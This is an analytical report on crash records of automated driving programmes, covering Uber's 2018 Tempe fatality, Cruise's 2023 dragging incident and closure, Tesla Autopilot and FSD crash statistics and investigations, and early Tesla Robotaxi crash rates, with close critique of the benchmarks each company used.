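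## Uber and Cruise: programmes ended by one crash

Unlike Waymo, Uber and Cruise did not build up a record long enough for analysts to compare one period with the next. Each company took its automated cars off public roads after a crash with a pedestrian, Uber in March 2018 and Cruise in October 2023. Both later resumed limited testing, but neither programme recovered.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

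On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. A safety driver was at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

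The SUV was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected her, about 350 feet ahead. From then on, the software classified her using lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
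| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path; too late to steer around it |
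| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the positions it had recorded for her, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Instead, it predicted her path from the type of object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an unknown object would stay still. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

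Uber had also limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly the braking could build up. Stopping from 44 mph within those limits takes about 41 metres, a distance the car covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Hard braking could still have made the impact less severe, but the software did not attempt it. When avoiding a crash required more braking than its limits allowed, the software waited one second to recheck the hazard and let the driver take over, but it did not alert the driver during that second. Uber had added the delay for fear that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. If a crash still looked unavoidable after the delay, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. The SUV had slowed by 5 mph, mostly for a planned right turn, when it hit the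 pedestrian at 39 mph.

Volvo had fitted the SUV with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's setup switched both off whenever its software was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so those results are probably optimistic.

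The only remaining safeguard was the safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one in autumn 2017 and rarely checked the cabin videos that would have shown drivers using their phones. The NTSB also cited weak state oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

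Uber's crash record gave little warning of the Tempe crash. Its cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Uber car struck something in only two: a bent post, and a parked car that a safety driver hit while swerving away from oncoming traffic. The fleet had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. As long as safety drivers were stepping in for people crossing the road, a count of crashes would not show that the software could not predict those people's paths.

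Uber then fixed the specific faults. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it braked without the one-second delay. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second employee back in the car. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But when testing resumed in December 2018, Uber limited it to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, which was far too little driving to show how much safer the cars had become. Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another developer of automated vehicles, in a deal announced in December 2020.

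### Cruise's first million driverless miles

Cruise announced in February 2023 that it had driven more than one million miles without safety drivers, fifteen months after its first driverless ride (*One Million Driverless Miles*, 2023). Nearly all of those miles were in San Francisco. Cruise later reported 36 collisions over that distance, one of which caused a reported injury.

Cruise compared its cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco and revised the comparison on 27 September 2023, according to PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*. The last column is calculated from the published percentages and human rates.

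| Type of collision | First comparison | Revised comparison | Cruise collisions implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −54% | −65% | about 23 |
| Cruise car mainly responsible | −92% | −94% | about 2 |
| Meaningful risk of injury | −73% | −74% | about 3 |

The same 23 or so collisions fit both comparisons, so the apparent improvement from 54% to 65% seems to come from a higher human benchmark. Cruise had 36 collisions in all but counted only those that the equipment in the human drivers' cars could also have detected.

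The revised benchmark came from 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving between 2016 and 2018. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* gives the human rate as 64.9 crashes per million miles, including 11.76 with a meaningful risk of injury. The first figure is 27 times the Insurance Institute's rate of police-reported crashes for the San Francisco area, mainly because instruments record small bumps that nobody reports. According to *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human driver benchmarks* (2023), from UMTRI, the University of Michigan institute that led the study, the researchers included only streets where Cruise planned to operate. The benchmark is therefore a closer match for Cruise's driving than national statistics are.

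Cruise's cars had only three collisions that carried a meaningful risk of injury, so the true reduction could have been anywhere from about 25% to 95%. The 94% figure has a different weakness, because Cruise itself judged which collisions its cars had mainly caused but assumed that human drivers were responsible for half of theirs. Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), also supported the benchmark study, and Cruise developed the statistical model that produced the human rate.

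### The San Francisco crash

On 2 October 2023, five days after the revised comparison, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk that she had entered against the signal. A driverless Cruise car was in the next lane. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's response, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash. Cruise filed their findings with California's Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

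The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. It carried her on its bonnet and roof, then threw her into the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided her only by starting to brake at that moment or earlier. It started braking 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at 18.6 mph. The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, but had not accounted for a possible collision between them. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided hitting her.

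The Cruise car stopped 1.78 seconds after contact, with the woman underneath. It then drove forward about 20 feet, dragging her and reaching 7.7 mph. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from registering this. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. The car stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

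Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Statistics that record only who caused the first collision would attribute the crash to the Nissan driver and omit Cruise's most serious error.

### What regulators were told, and how Cruise closed

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Staff met city officials, NHTSA and the California DMV that day and played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed it. They did not mention the dragging aloud, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. Journalists saw only a version that ended before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless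 permits.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise had intended to mislead them. It did not interview the regulators. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions and almost nothing about Cruise's dealings with GM.

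Cruise paused its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). In November 2023, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to correct how the software responded to a collision. The Public Utilities Commission later fined the company $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's first written crash reports had left out the dragging. In a settlement with the US Justice Department in November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

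GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash was not the only cause, but it had kept Cruise from carrying passengers for more than a year while Waymo expanded.

### Why Cruise has no independent crash rate

In the Insurance Institute's review of federal crash reports, Teoh and colleagues found 41 possibly police-reportable driverless Cruise crashes up to the end of 2024, 38 of them in 2023. They were sure that 27 of the 41 were police-reportable, compared with 25 of Waymo's 64. They judged that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in nine crashes (22%), compared with ten (16%) for Waymo.

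Cruise did not publish the driverless mileage for the same places and months that would be needed to turn these counts into a crash rate. Its best-known total, "over five million miles", is a round number that outsiders cannot check or divide by city or year. If all five million miles were driverless, 41 crashes would be about 8 per million miles, roughly five times Waymo's rate in San Francisco. That rate is also more than three times the Institute's human rate of 2.40 for the whole San Francisco area, but injury crashes are about three times as frequent in the city itself as in that wider area. If the same is true of all police-reported crashes, Cruise's cars crashed about as often as human drivers in the city.

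An analysis of the whole industry can also leave out Cruise's crashes by accident, because Waymo's federal reports list the operator of a driverless car as "None", while Cruise's list a remote operator. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* shows that selecting only "None" leaves 456 driverless incidents from 2021 to 2024, of which 455 are Waymo's.

### When a weak fleet leaves

Suppose an industry has two fleets, and the weaker one closes after the first year.

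| | Year 1: miles (millions) | Crashes | Rate per million | Year 2: miles (millions) | Crashes | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger fleet | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 30 | 36 | 1.2 |
| Weaker fleet | 10 | 50 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Industry | 30 | 70 | 2.3 | 30 | 36 | 1.2 |

The industry's crash rate falls by almost half, although no system has learned anything and the surviving fleet has become 20% worse.

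Cruise's departure may have had a similar effect on the Institute's figures. The share of Level 4 crashes serious enough for a possible police report fell from 30% in 2023 to 17% in 2024. Much of that drop could have come from Cruise's absence rather than from the technology having milder crashes, because the share over the whole study was 35% for Cruise and about 18% for everyone else.

Removing unsafe operators can still make an industry safer. In the example, there are 34 fewer crashes over the same 30 million miles, and people are spared injury whether software improved or a bad company closed. The threat of losing a permit also gives the remaining companies a reason to be careful and to report crashes honestly.

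Closing programmes after a crash makes the remaining fleets safer on average only if the programmes that close are the more dangerous ones, and a single crash is poor evidence of that. Suppose one fleet averages a serious crash every 20 million miles and drives 20 million miles a year, while another averages one every 5 million miles and drives 5 million. Both average one serious crash a year, so closing whichever fleet crashes first is as likely to remove the safer fleet as the more dangerous one. The investigations of Uber and Cruise provided much better evidence than the crashes alone, because they found faults in the software and in how the companies were run.

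An operator's departure can also lower the industry average only once. A learning curve fitted to the industry's rates of 2.3 and 1.2 would predict another fall in the third year, but there is no weak fleet left to remove. If a new company enters with immature software, the average could rise again even while every existing fleet improves.

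## Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and other driver assistance

Tesla's customers watch the road in their own cars, as Uber's paid safety drivers did, but over far greater distances. By February 2026 they had driven more than 8.2 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) switched on, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. That is about 30 times the driverless distance Waymo had covered by June.

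Tesla has two main driver assistance systems. Autopilot, introduced in 2015, steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, mainly on motorways. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also turns at junctions, responds to traffic lights and handles roundabouts. Both are Level 2 systems, so Tesla's crash rates measure the driver and the software together. The company's driverless taxis have a separate crash record.

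### Autopilot's miles per crash

Since the third quarter of 2018, Tesla has published the average distance between Autopilot crashes. It counts a crash, no matter who caused it, if an air bag or other active restraint deployed and Autopilot was on at any time in the five seconds before impact. Tesla says these restraints deploy in nearly any crash at about 12 mph or above.

| Period | Autopilot on (million miles per crash) | Teslas without Autopilot on |
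|---|---|---|
| 2018, second half | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2019 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 2020 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 2021 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| 2022 | – | 1.4 |
| 2023, first quarter | 5.2 | – |
| 2024, first quarter | 7.6 | – |
| 2025, first quarter | 7.4 | – |
| 2025, third quarter | 6.4 | about 1.0 |

The rows up to 2022 are averages of the quarterly rates that the engineer Noah Goodall collected from Tesla's website for *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023). His note has no Autopilot rates for 2022. The next two figures come from Kane's *Tesla Autopilot Data Shows Improved Q1 2024* (2024), which reported a 47% improvement in a year. The 2025 Autopilot figures come from EVDances' *A Promising Headline, a Troubling Trend*, and Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025) gives the comparison with Teslas not using Autopilot.

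The crash rate with Autopilot on fell by 36% between late 2018 and 2021, while the rate without it rose by 14%. Kane (2024), in *Tesla Autopilot Crash Data Shows Little To No Improvement For 2023*, found almost no progress that year, so most of the later 47% improvement must have come around the start of 2024, which is oddly sudden. New software could have caused it, but so could a change in who used Autopilot or in Tesla's counting method.

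Autopilot's crash rate rose by 17% between the first and third quarters of 2025. Seasonal variation does not explain the increase, because the rate usually falls between those quarters, as it did in 2019, 2020 and 2021.

### Autopilot against the average driver

Electrek reported that in early 2019 Tesla compared Autopilot's 2.87 million miles per crash with a US average of 436,000. By late 2025 the company was using a US average of 702,000 miles, and its figures still made Autopilot look nine times safer, but factors other than Autopilot's safety explain most of that gap.

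Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, while the US average covers every kind of road. Tesla's cars are also newer than most. The average vehicle in North America is 12.6 years old, and many cars of that age have no automatic emergency braking. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed US drivers. Drivers under 25 crash about twice as often as average.

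The two figures also cover different crashes. Tesla counts only those severe enough to set off a restraint, while most police-reported crashes cause only property damage. The 436,000-mile figure is based on crashes instead of crashed vehicles, an error in the other direction that partly offsets this difference.

Autopilot's crash figures look better because they leave out crashes that drivers prevent by taking over in time. If a driver takes over more than five seconds before an impact, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. Drivers also often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a motorway, when the risk is higher, so the manual figures include some of the hardest driving.

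### Goodall's adjustment

*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) estimates how much of Autopilot's advantage came from the roads where it was used. It compares Teslas using Autopilot with Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as emergency braking, turned on. This comparison removed most of the difference between new Teslas and the older national fleet.

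He took his road-use figures from a 2018 study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. About 93% of Autopilot miles and 30% of manual miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which he treated as motorways. In a separate study that recorded thousands of volunteers driving their own cars, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile on other roads as on motorways.

If the crash rate is 1 on motorways and 2.01 on other roads, the expected rate for Autopilot's mix of roads is 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07. For the volunteers' driving, 28% of which was on motorways, it is 0.28 × 1 + 0.72 × 2.01 = 1.73. Autopilot's reported rate therefore has to be raised by about 61% to estimate what it might be on the volunteers' mix of roads. The manual rate rises by only about 1%.

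| Average, mid-2018 to early 2021 | Autopilot (crashes per 100 million miles) | Manual with active safety | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Tesla reported | 27.6 | 48.7 | −43% |
| Adjusted for road type | 44.6 | 49.4 | −10% |
| Adjusted for road type and driver age | about 49 | about 55 | −10% |

The age adjustment adds about 11% to both rates, so it leaves the relative gap between them unchanged. It matters only for comparisons with the general public.

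The remaining 10% is very uncertain. If Goodall's other numbers are kept, Autopilot's advantage disappears when ordinary roads have 2.33 times the crash rate of motorways instead of 2.01. Tesla's data for 2025 give a ratio of about 3.5 for air bag crashes in manually driven cars. At that ratio, Autopilot's adjusted crash rate would have been about a third higher than the manual one. This does not show that Autopilot was more dangerous, because Tesla defines motorways more narrowly than Goodall did and its data come from later years, but it does mean that the early reports are not enough to determine whether Autopilot made driving safer.

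Goodall's adjusted figures contain some evidence of improvement. Autopilot's crash rate averaged 2% below the manual rate in 2018 and 2019, and 19% below it from 2020 to early 2021. But he put the share of Autopilot driving on motorways at 93% throughout, although Autopilot's use may have changed in those years. The pandemic also altered traffic.

In January 2023, Tesla revised its past reports, merging manual driving with and without active safety features into a single comparison group. Goodall found that the merged crash rate was close to the old rate without those features, although most drivers leave them on. In most quarters it was higher than both old rates, which is impossible for an average of the two unless Tesla also reclassified crashes or removed miles. For the quarters in the table, the revision increased Autopilot's apparent advantage from 43% to 62%.

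### Full Self-Driving's newer figures

Tesla began publishing detailed FSD figures in November 2025. It reported 715 major collisions in about 3.6 billion miles in North America, or one every 5.1 million miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). A collision counts as major if an air bag or similar restraint deploys, and as minor if none does but the car's speed changes by at least 5 mph within 0.15 seconds.

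By spring 2026, according to Electrek, the FSD figure was 5.3 million miles. The other rows below come from Tesla's February release.

| Group | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| FSD on | 5.3 million |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety | 2.2 million |
| Teslas driven manually, without active safety | 0.86 million |
| US average | 0.66 million |

FSD looks eight times safer than the US average, but manually driven Teslas with modern safety features also look more than three times safer than that average. FSD looks about 2.4 times safer than those Teslas. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman called the November release "marketing puffery".

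The US average is only roughly comparable with Tesla's figure for major collisions. To calculate the average, Tesla says it divides the miles driven by all US vehicles by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger car was towed away. A car can be in such a crash without any of its air bags deploying, so the average includes milder crashes than Tesla counts for its own cars. Tesla also had no national figures for motorways alone, so it estimated them from the pattern in its own manually driven cars.

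Tesla's *Article 39*, data supporting its application for approval in Europe, allows a better comparison. It gives FSD's crashes and miles by road type for January to October 2025 and covers only cars with Tesla's newer computer, Hardware 4.

| Road | FSD (major collisions per million miles) | Manual with active safety | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.12 | 0.21 | −45% |
| Main road | 0.14 | 0.46 | −69% |
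| Urban through road | 0.38 | 0.76 | −50% |
| Local street | 0.60 | 1.00 | −40% |
| All miles | 0.20 | 0.51 | −61% |
| All, with manual driving weighted to FSD's roads | 0.20 | 0.39 | −49% |

Motorways made up 63% of FSD's miles and 46% of manual miles. Weighting the manual rates to match FSD's mix of roads reduces FSD's advantage from 61% to 49%, a much smaller correction than Goodall's for Autopilot.

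A 49% reduction would be a large benefit if FSD caused it, but Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for weather, traffic, time of day or driving difficulty. Drivers choose when to use FSD, and they may prefer to drive themselves in heavy rain or confusing roadworks. The manual group also appears to include older Teslas, while the FSD group includes only cars with the newer computer.

Outsiders also have to trust the counts. The Verge Today's *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading* quotes Goodall as telling The Verge that he has very little faith in them because of Tesla's record. But Tesla says it checked the counts over several months with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

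EVWire reported that FSD had no collisions in 26 million motorway miles across five European countries from 10 April to 26 July 2026. Manually driven Teslas had 88 collisions in 266.8 million miles. At that rate FSD would have had about nine, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. But the FSD drivers were in their first months with the system, when they may have watched it most closely.

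### Whether FSD has improved

Tesla's application also divides the record into periods. The figures below cover all road types. October is listed on its own because the data end that month in both years.

| Period | FSD miles (millions) | Major collisions | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | 37 | 7 | 0.19 |
| April to June 2024 | 149 | 42 | 0.28 |
| July to September 2024 | 141 | 36 | 0.26 |
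| October 2024 | 95 | 21 | 0.22 |
| January to March 2025 | 417 | 73 | 0.18 |
| April to June 2025 | 512 | 113 | 0.22 |
| July to September 2025 | 704 | 136 | 0.19 |
| October 2025 | 279 | 60 | 0.21 |

FSD's overall rate of major collisions fell by 20% between 2024 and 2025, even though more of its driving was on city streets, where crashes are more common. If the rate on each type of road had stayed at its 2024 level, FSD would have had about 539 major collisions in 2025. It had 382, which is 29% fewer (95% interval 12% to 43%). The same calculation for manually driven Teslas gives a fall of only 3%, so safer roads or milder weather cannot explain much of the change. Newer hardware probably doesn't explain it either, because all the FSD cars had the same generation of computer.

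The annual mileage figures in Briefly's *Tesla owners surpass 8 billion miles driven on FSD Supervised* imply that the fleet had driven about 1.9 billion miles in total by mid-2024 and 5.1 billion by mid-2025, or almost one and a half doublings. On a learning curve, the 29% fall over that period is equivalent to a fall of about 21% per doubling, with an interval of 8% to 32%.

But the improvement looks more like a single drop than a gradual decline. Tesla released version 13 of the software at the end of 2024, and the crash rate in early 2025 was lower than for most of the previous year. The crash rate did not fall again after that, although total experience nearly doubled between early 2025 and October.

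Major collisions fell by about 40% or more on each type of road except motorways, where they rose by 17%. Only the fall on urban through roads was clearly larger than chance would produce, and the rise on motorways could easily have been chance. Minor collisions fell by about 40% on all three types of ordinary road, with enough crashes on each to rule out chance. Better software is a plausible explanation, but the drivers supervising it also changed as use of FSD more than quadrupled, and that can affect the crash rate too.

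### When better software makes worse supervisors

A Level 2 crash usually happens when the software makes a mistake or another road user creates a danger, and the driver responds too late. Better software makes fewer mistakes but can also make drivers less careful, and these effects could cancel out.

| | Earlier software | Better software |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between dangerous errors | 10,000 | 100,000 |
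| Errors the driver fails to correct | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |
| Miles between crashes | 5 million | 5 million |

The software has become ten times more reliable, yet the car crashes just as often. FSD's crash rate could therefore have held steady during 2025 because the software had stopped improving, or because it kept improving while drivers paid less attention. Tesla reports that drivers now disengage FSD less often, which could mean the software makes fewer mistakes, drivers trust it more, or both.

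The example also shows why a rate of one crash every five million miles is weak evidence of how FSD would perform without a driver. The better software in the table would still make 50 dangerous errors over that distance.

Tesla offers some evidence that its drivers stay alert. On motorways, its monitoring system detected 0.44 signs of fatigue per 1,000 miles with FSD on and 1.34 in manual driving. Drivers may find FSD less tiring, but Tesla says its drowsiness warning responds to "fatigued driving patterns", which a tired driver may show less often when the software is steering. Signs of fatigue also don't measure distraction, such as looking at a phone.

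### Federal investigations

Driver inattention was central to NHTSA's longest investigation of Autopilot. The agency opened it in August 2021, after Teslas had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped on the road. It closed the case in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes and identifying 467 that fitted patterns of concern. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to have contributed.

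Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 for a software update that added warnings and checks on the driver's attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked, partly because of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. NHTSA was also concerned that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but determining whether such crashes became rarer would require knowing the miles driven before and after it.

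NHTSA made a mistake about mileage when it announced in January 2017 that air bag crashes had fallen by almost 40% in Teslas after the company added Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* re-examined the data, obtained through a lawsuit, and found that the mileage at the time of installation appeared to be missing for many of the cars. Leaving out miles driven before a change makes the earlier crash rate look too high and the change look more effective than it was.

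In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and dust, after four crashes reported under the Standing General Order. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the step that usually comes before a recall (NHTSA, 2026). The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars. By then the agency had linked nine crashes, one of them fatal, to the problem and was examining six more, according to Just Auto. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later software update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to respond to its questions, according to Basenor's *NHTSA Demands Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' Doc*.

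Another investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and moving into oncoming lanes. It covers 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a car using FSD entered a junction on a red light. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, three FSD investigations were open in March 2026.

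Some investigations find no serious defect. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year-old inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little danger to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The cause of a single crash can also be hard to establish. After a Tesla struck a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman, early reports said driver assistance had been in use. Federal investigators later found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

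Tesla accounted for 40 of the 43 fatal crashes reported under the federal order, according to an analysis cited in *Tesla autopilot fsd crash report delay nhtsa* (The Verge Today, 2025). Tesla has a very large fleet, and its cars send crash data back to the company, so this count does not show that its systems are more dangerous than those of other carmakers. The count may still be incomplete. In August, NHTSA (2025) began an audit of late crash reports from Tesla, which blamed a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

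### Other carmakers and automatic braking

Researchers can use insurance data to study partial automation without relying on carmakers' crash counts. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of Nissan and BMW cars based on insurance claims and police-reported crashes. They compared cars that had partial automation with similar ones that had only crash-avoidance features or neither. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented additional crashes.

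That result doesn't contradict Tesla's 49%. The Nissan and BMW systems were simpler than FSD, and the studies compared cars with and without the equipment, whether or not drivers had it switched on. If drivers use a system for a tenth of their miles and it halves their crash rate there, their total crashes fall by 5% at most, which is hard to detect. An important advantage of comparing whole cars is that it includes crashes that happen just after a driver takes over, and the result is the same whether difficult driving is counted as assisted or manual.

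Automatic emergency braking has a much clearer record. IIHS found that cars with it had about 50% fewer police-reported rear-end crashes, and a study pooling data from several carmakers found a reduction of up to 52%. The system acts only when a crash is imminent, so the driver has to keep driving and has less opportunity to stop paying attention. Most drivers also leave it on. Researchers who checked 659 cars with front crash prevention at service centres found it switched on in 93% of them, so the comparison is much less affected by drivers choosing to use the system only on easy roads.

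## Tesla's Robotaxi, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

Waymo's record covers only one company, so it cannot show whether other fleets would follow the same course. Newer robotaxi fleets provide the closest available test. If their first driverless miles are as safe as Waymo's are now, they have probably benefited from the industry's experience. If those miles are no safer than Waymo's first ones, each company may have to learn for itself. Among the newer fleets, Tesla's Robotaxi has the most usable public data on crashes and mileage, although outsiders had to estimate much of the mileage until the autumn of 2026.

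### Three kinds of Tesla mile

Tesla launched its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Nobody sat in the driver's seat, so the miles were driverless in the usual sense, but the monitor had a kill switch, as TechSpot reported. Tesla began running cars without monitors on 22 January 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a safety driver sits at the wheel and uses FSD (Supervised), according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

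A single mileage total can mix all three. By July 2026, paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, including 380,000 in cars without a monitor, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. A Tesla employee was aboard for about 85% of the paid miles. The total appears to include the Bay Area, where crashes count as Level 2 and go into a separate federal file.

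### The crash rate and the missing mileage

NHTSA changed its reporting rules before Tesla's first reported robotaxi crash in July 2025, so the same federal rules cover Tesla's whole record. The first three rows below are running totals for Austin robotaxis with a monitor aboard.

| Record | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Rate (per million miles) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored, to October 2025 | 4 | 0.25 | 16 | 4 to 41 |
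| Monitored, to November 2025 | 9 | 0.5 | 18 | 8 to 34 |
| Monitored, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 0.8 (estimate) | 17.5 | 10 to 29 |
| Unmonitored, to September 2026 | 24 | 2.0 | 12 | 8 to 18 |

The first row comes from TechSpot, the second from Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*, and the third from Fortune (2026). The last row uses Motorhead's (2026) count of federal reports, from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla. That row's mileage comes from Tesla's quarterly results, which put the unmonitored total at nearly 3.2 million kilometres, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026).

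The estimate of 800,000 miles is uncertain. Electrek used a total of about 500,000 miles for Tesla through November 2025, while Fortune gave 700,000 paid miles for the same date. Bay Area trips could explain the difference. Tesla said in October 2025 that its cars there had covered a million miles with a driver, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. In the next table, the crash count stays at 14 and only the mileage changes.

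| Miles assumed (millions) | Rate (per million miles) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 23 | 13 to 39 |
| 0.8 | 17.5 | 10 to 29 |
| 1.0 | 14 | 8 to 23 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 6 to 20 |

Doubling the mileage estimate would halve the rate, and chance widens the range further, so the true rate could be anywhere from 6 to 39 crashes per million miles. Tesla can still be compared with Waymo, which had 7.4 reported crashes of any kind per million driverless miles up to 2024, according to the Insurance Institute's data. To match that rate with 14 crashes, Tesla's cars would have needed to drive 1.9 million miles, more than twice the estimate. The older federal rules also covered more trivial contacts, which makes Waymo's rate look worse by comparison.

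### The critics' comparison

Fortune compared the 14 crashes with two figures for human drivers. The first, from Tesla's own safety reports, is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, or about 3.5 over 800,000 miles. The second, which Fortune attributes to NHTSA, is one crash every 500,000 miles, or 1.6 over the same distance. Tesla's cars therefore seemed to crash about four times as often as people by the first figure and more than eight times as often by the second.

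The larger multiple is unfair to Tesla because its benchmark, one crash every 500,000 miles, is close to the national rate of police-reported crashes, not crashed vehicles. Against the rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, Tesla's multiple falls to about five. Many of Tesla's 14 crashes may also have been too minor for a police report. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 17% of Waymo's reported driverless crashes were, or might have been, serious enough for one. If the same were true of Tesla's crashes, its rate would be about 3 per million miles, slightly below the human rate. If half were serious enough, which is plausible under the amended federal rules, Tesla's rate would be 2.7 times the human rate.

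The monitors were there to prevent crashes, so the software alone would probably have had more than 14. Adjusting for this is harder because nobody outside Tesla knows how often the monitors stepped in.

For a long time, outsiders could not judge how severe the crashes were either, because Tesla withheld the description of every robotaxi crash as confidential business information, while Waymo and Zoox published theirs. The remaining fields gave only outlines, such as the animal hit at 27 mph, the collision with a cyclist and the 6 mph collision while backing up in Electrek's list for September 2025. According to Claims Journal, Tesla first reported the July 2025 crash as involving only property damage and later filed another report on it.

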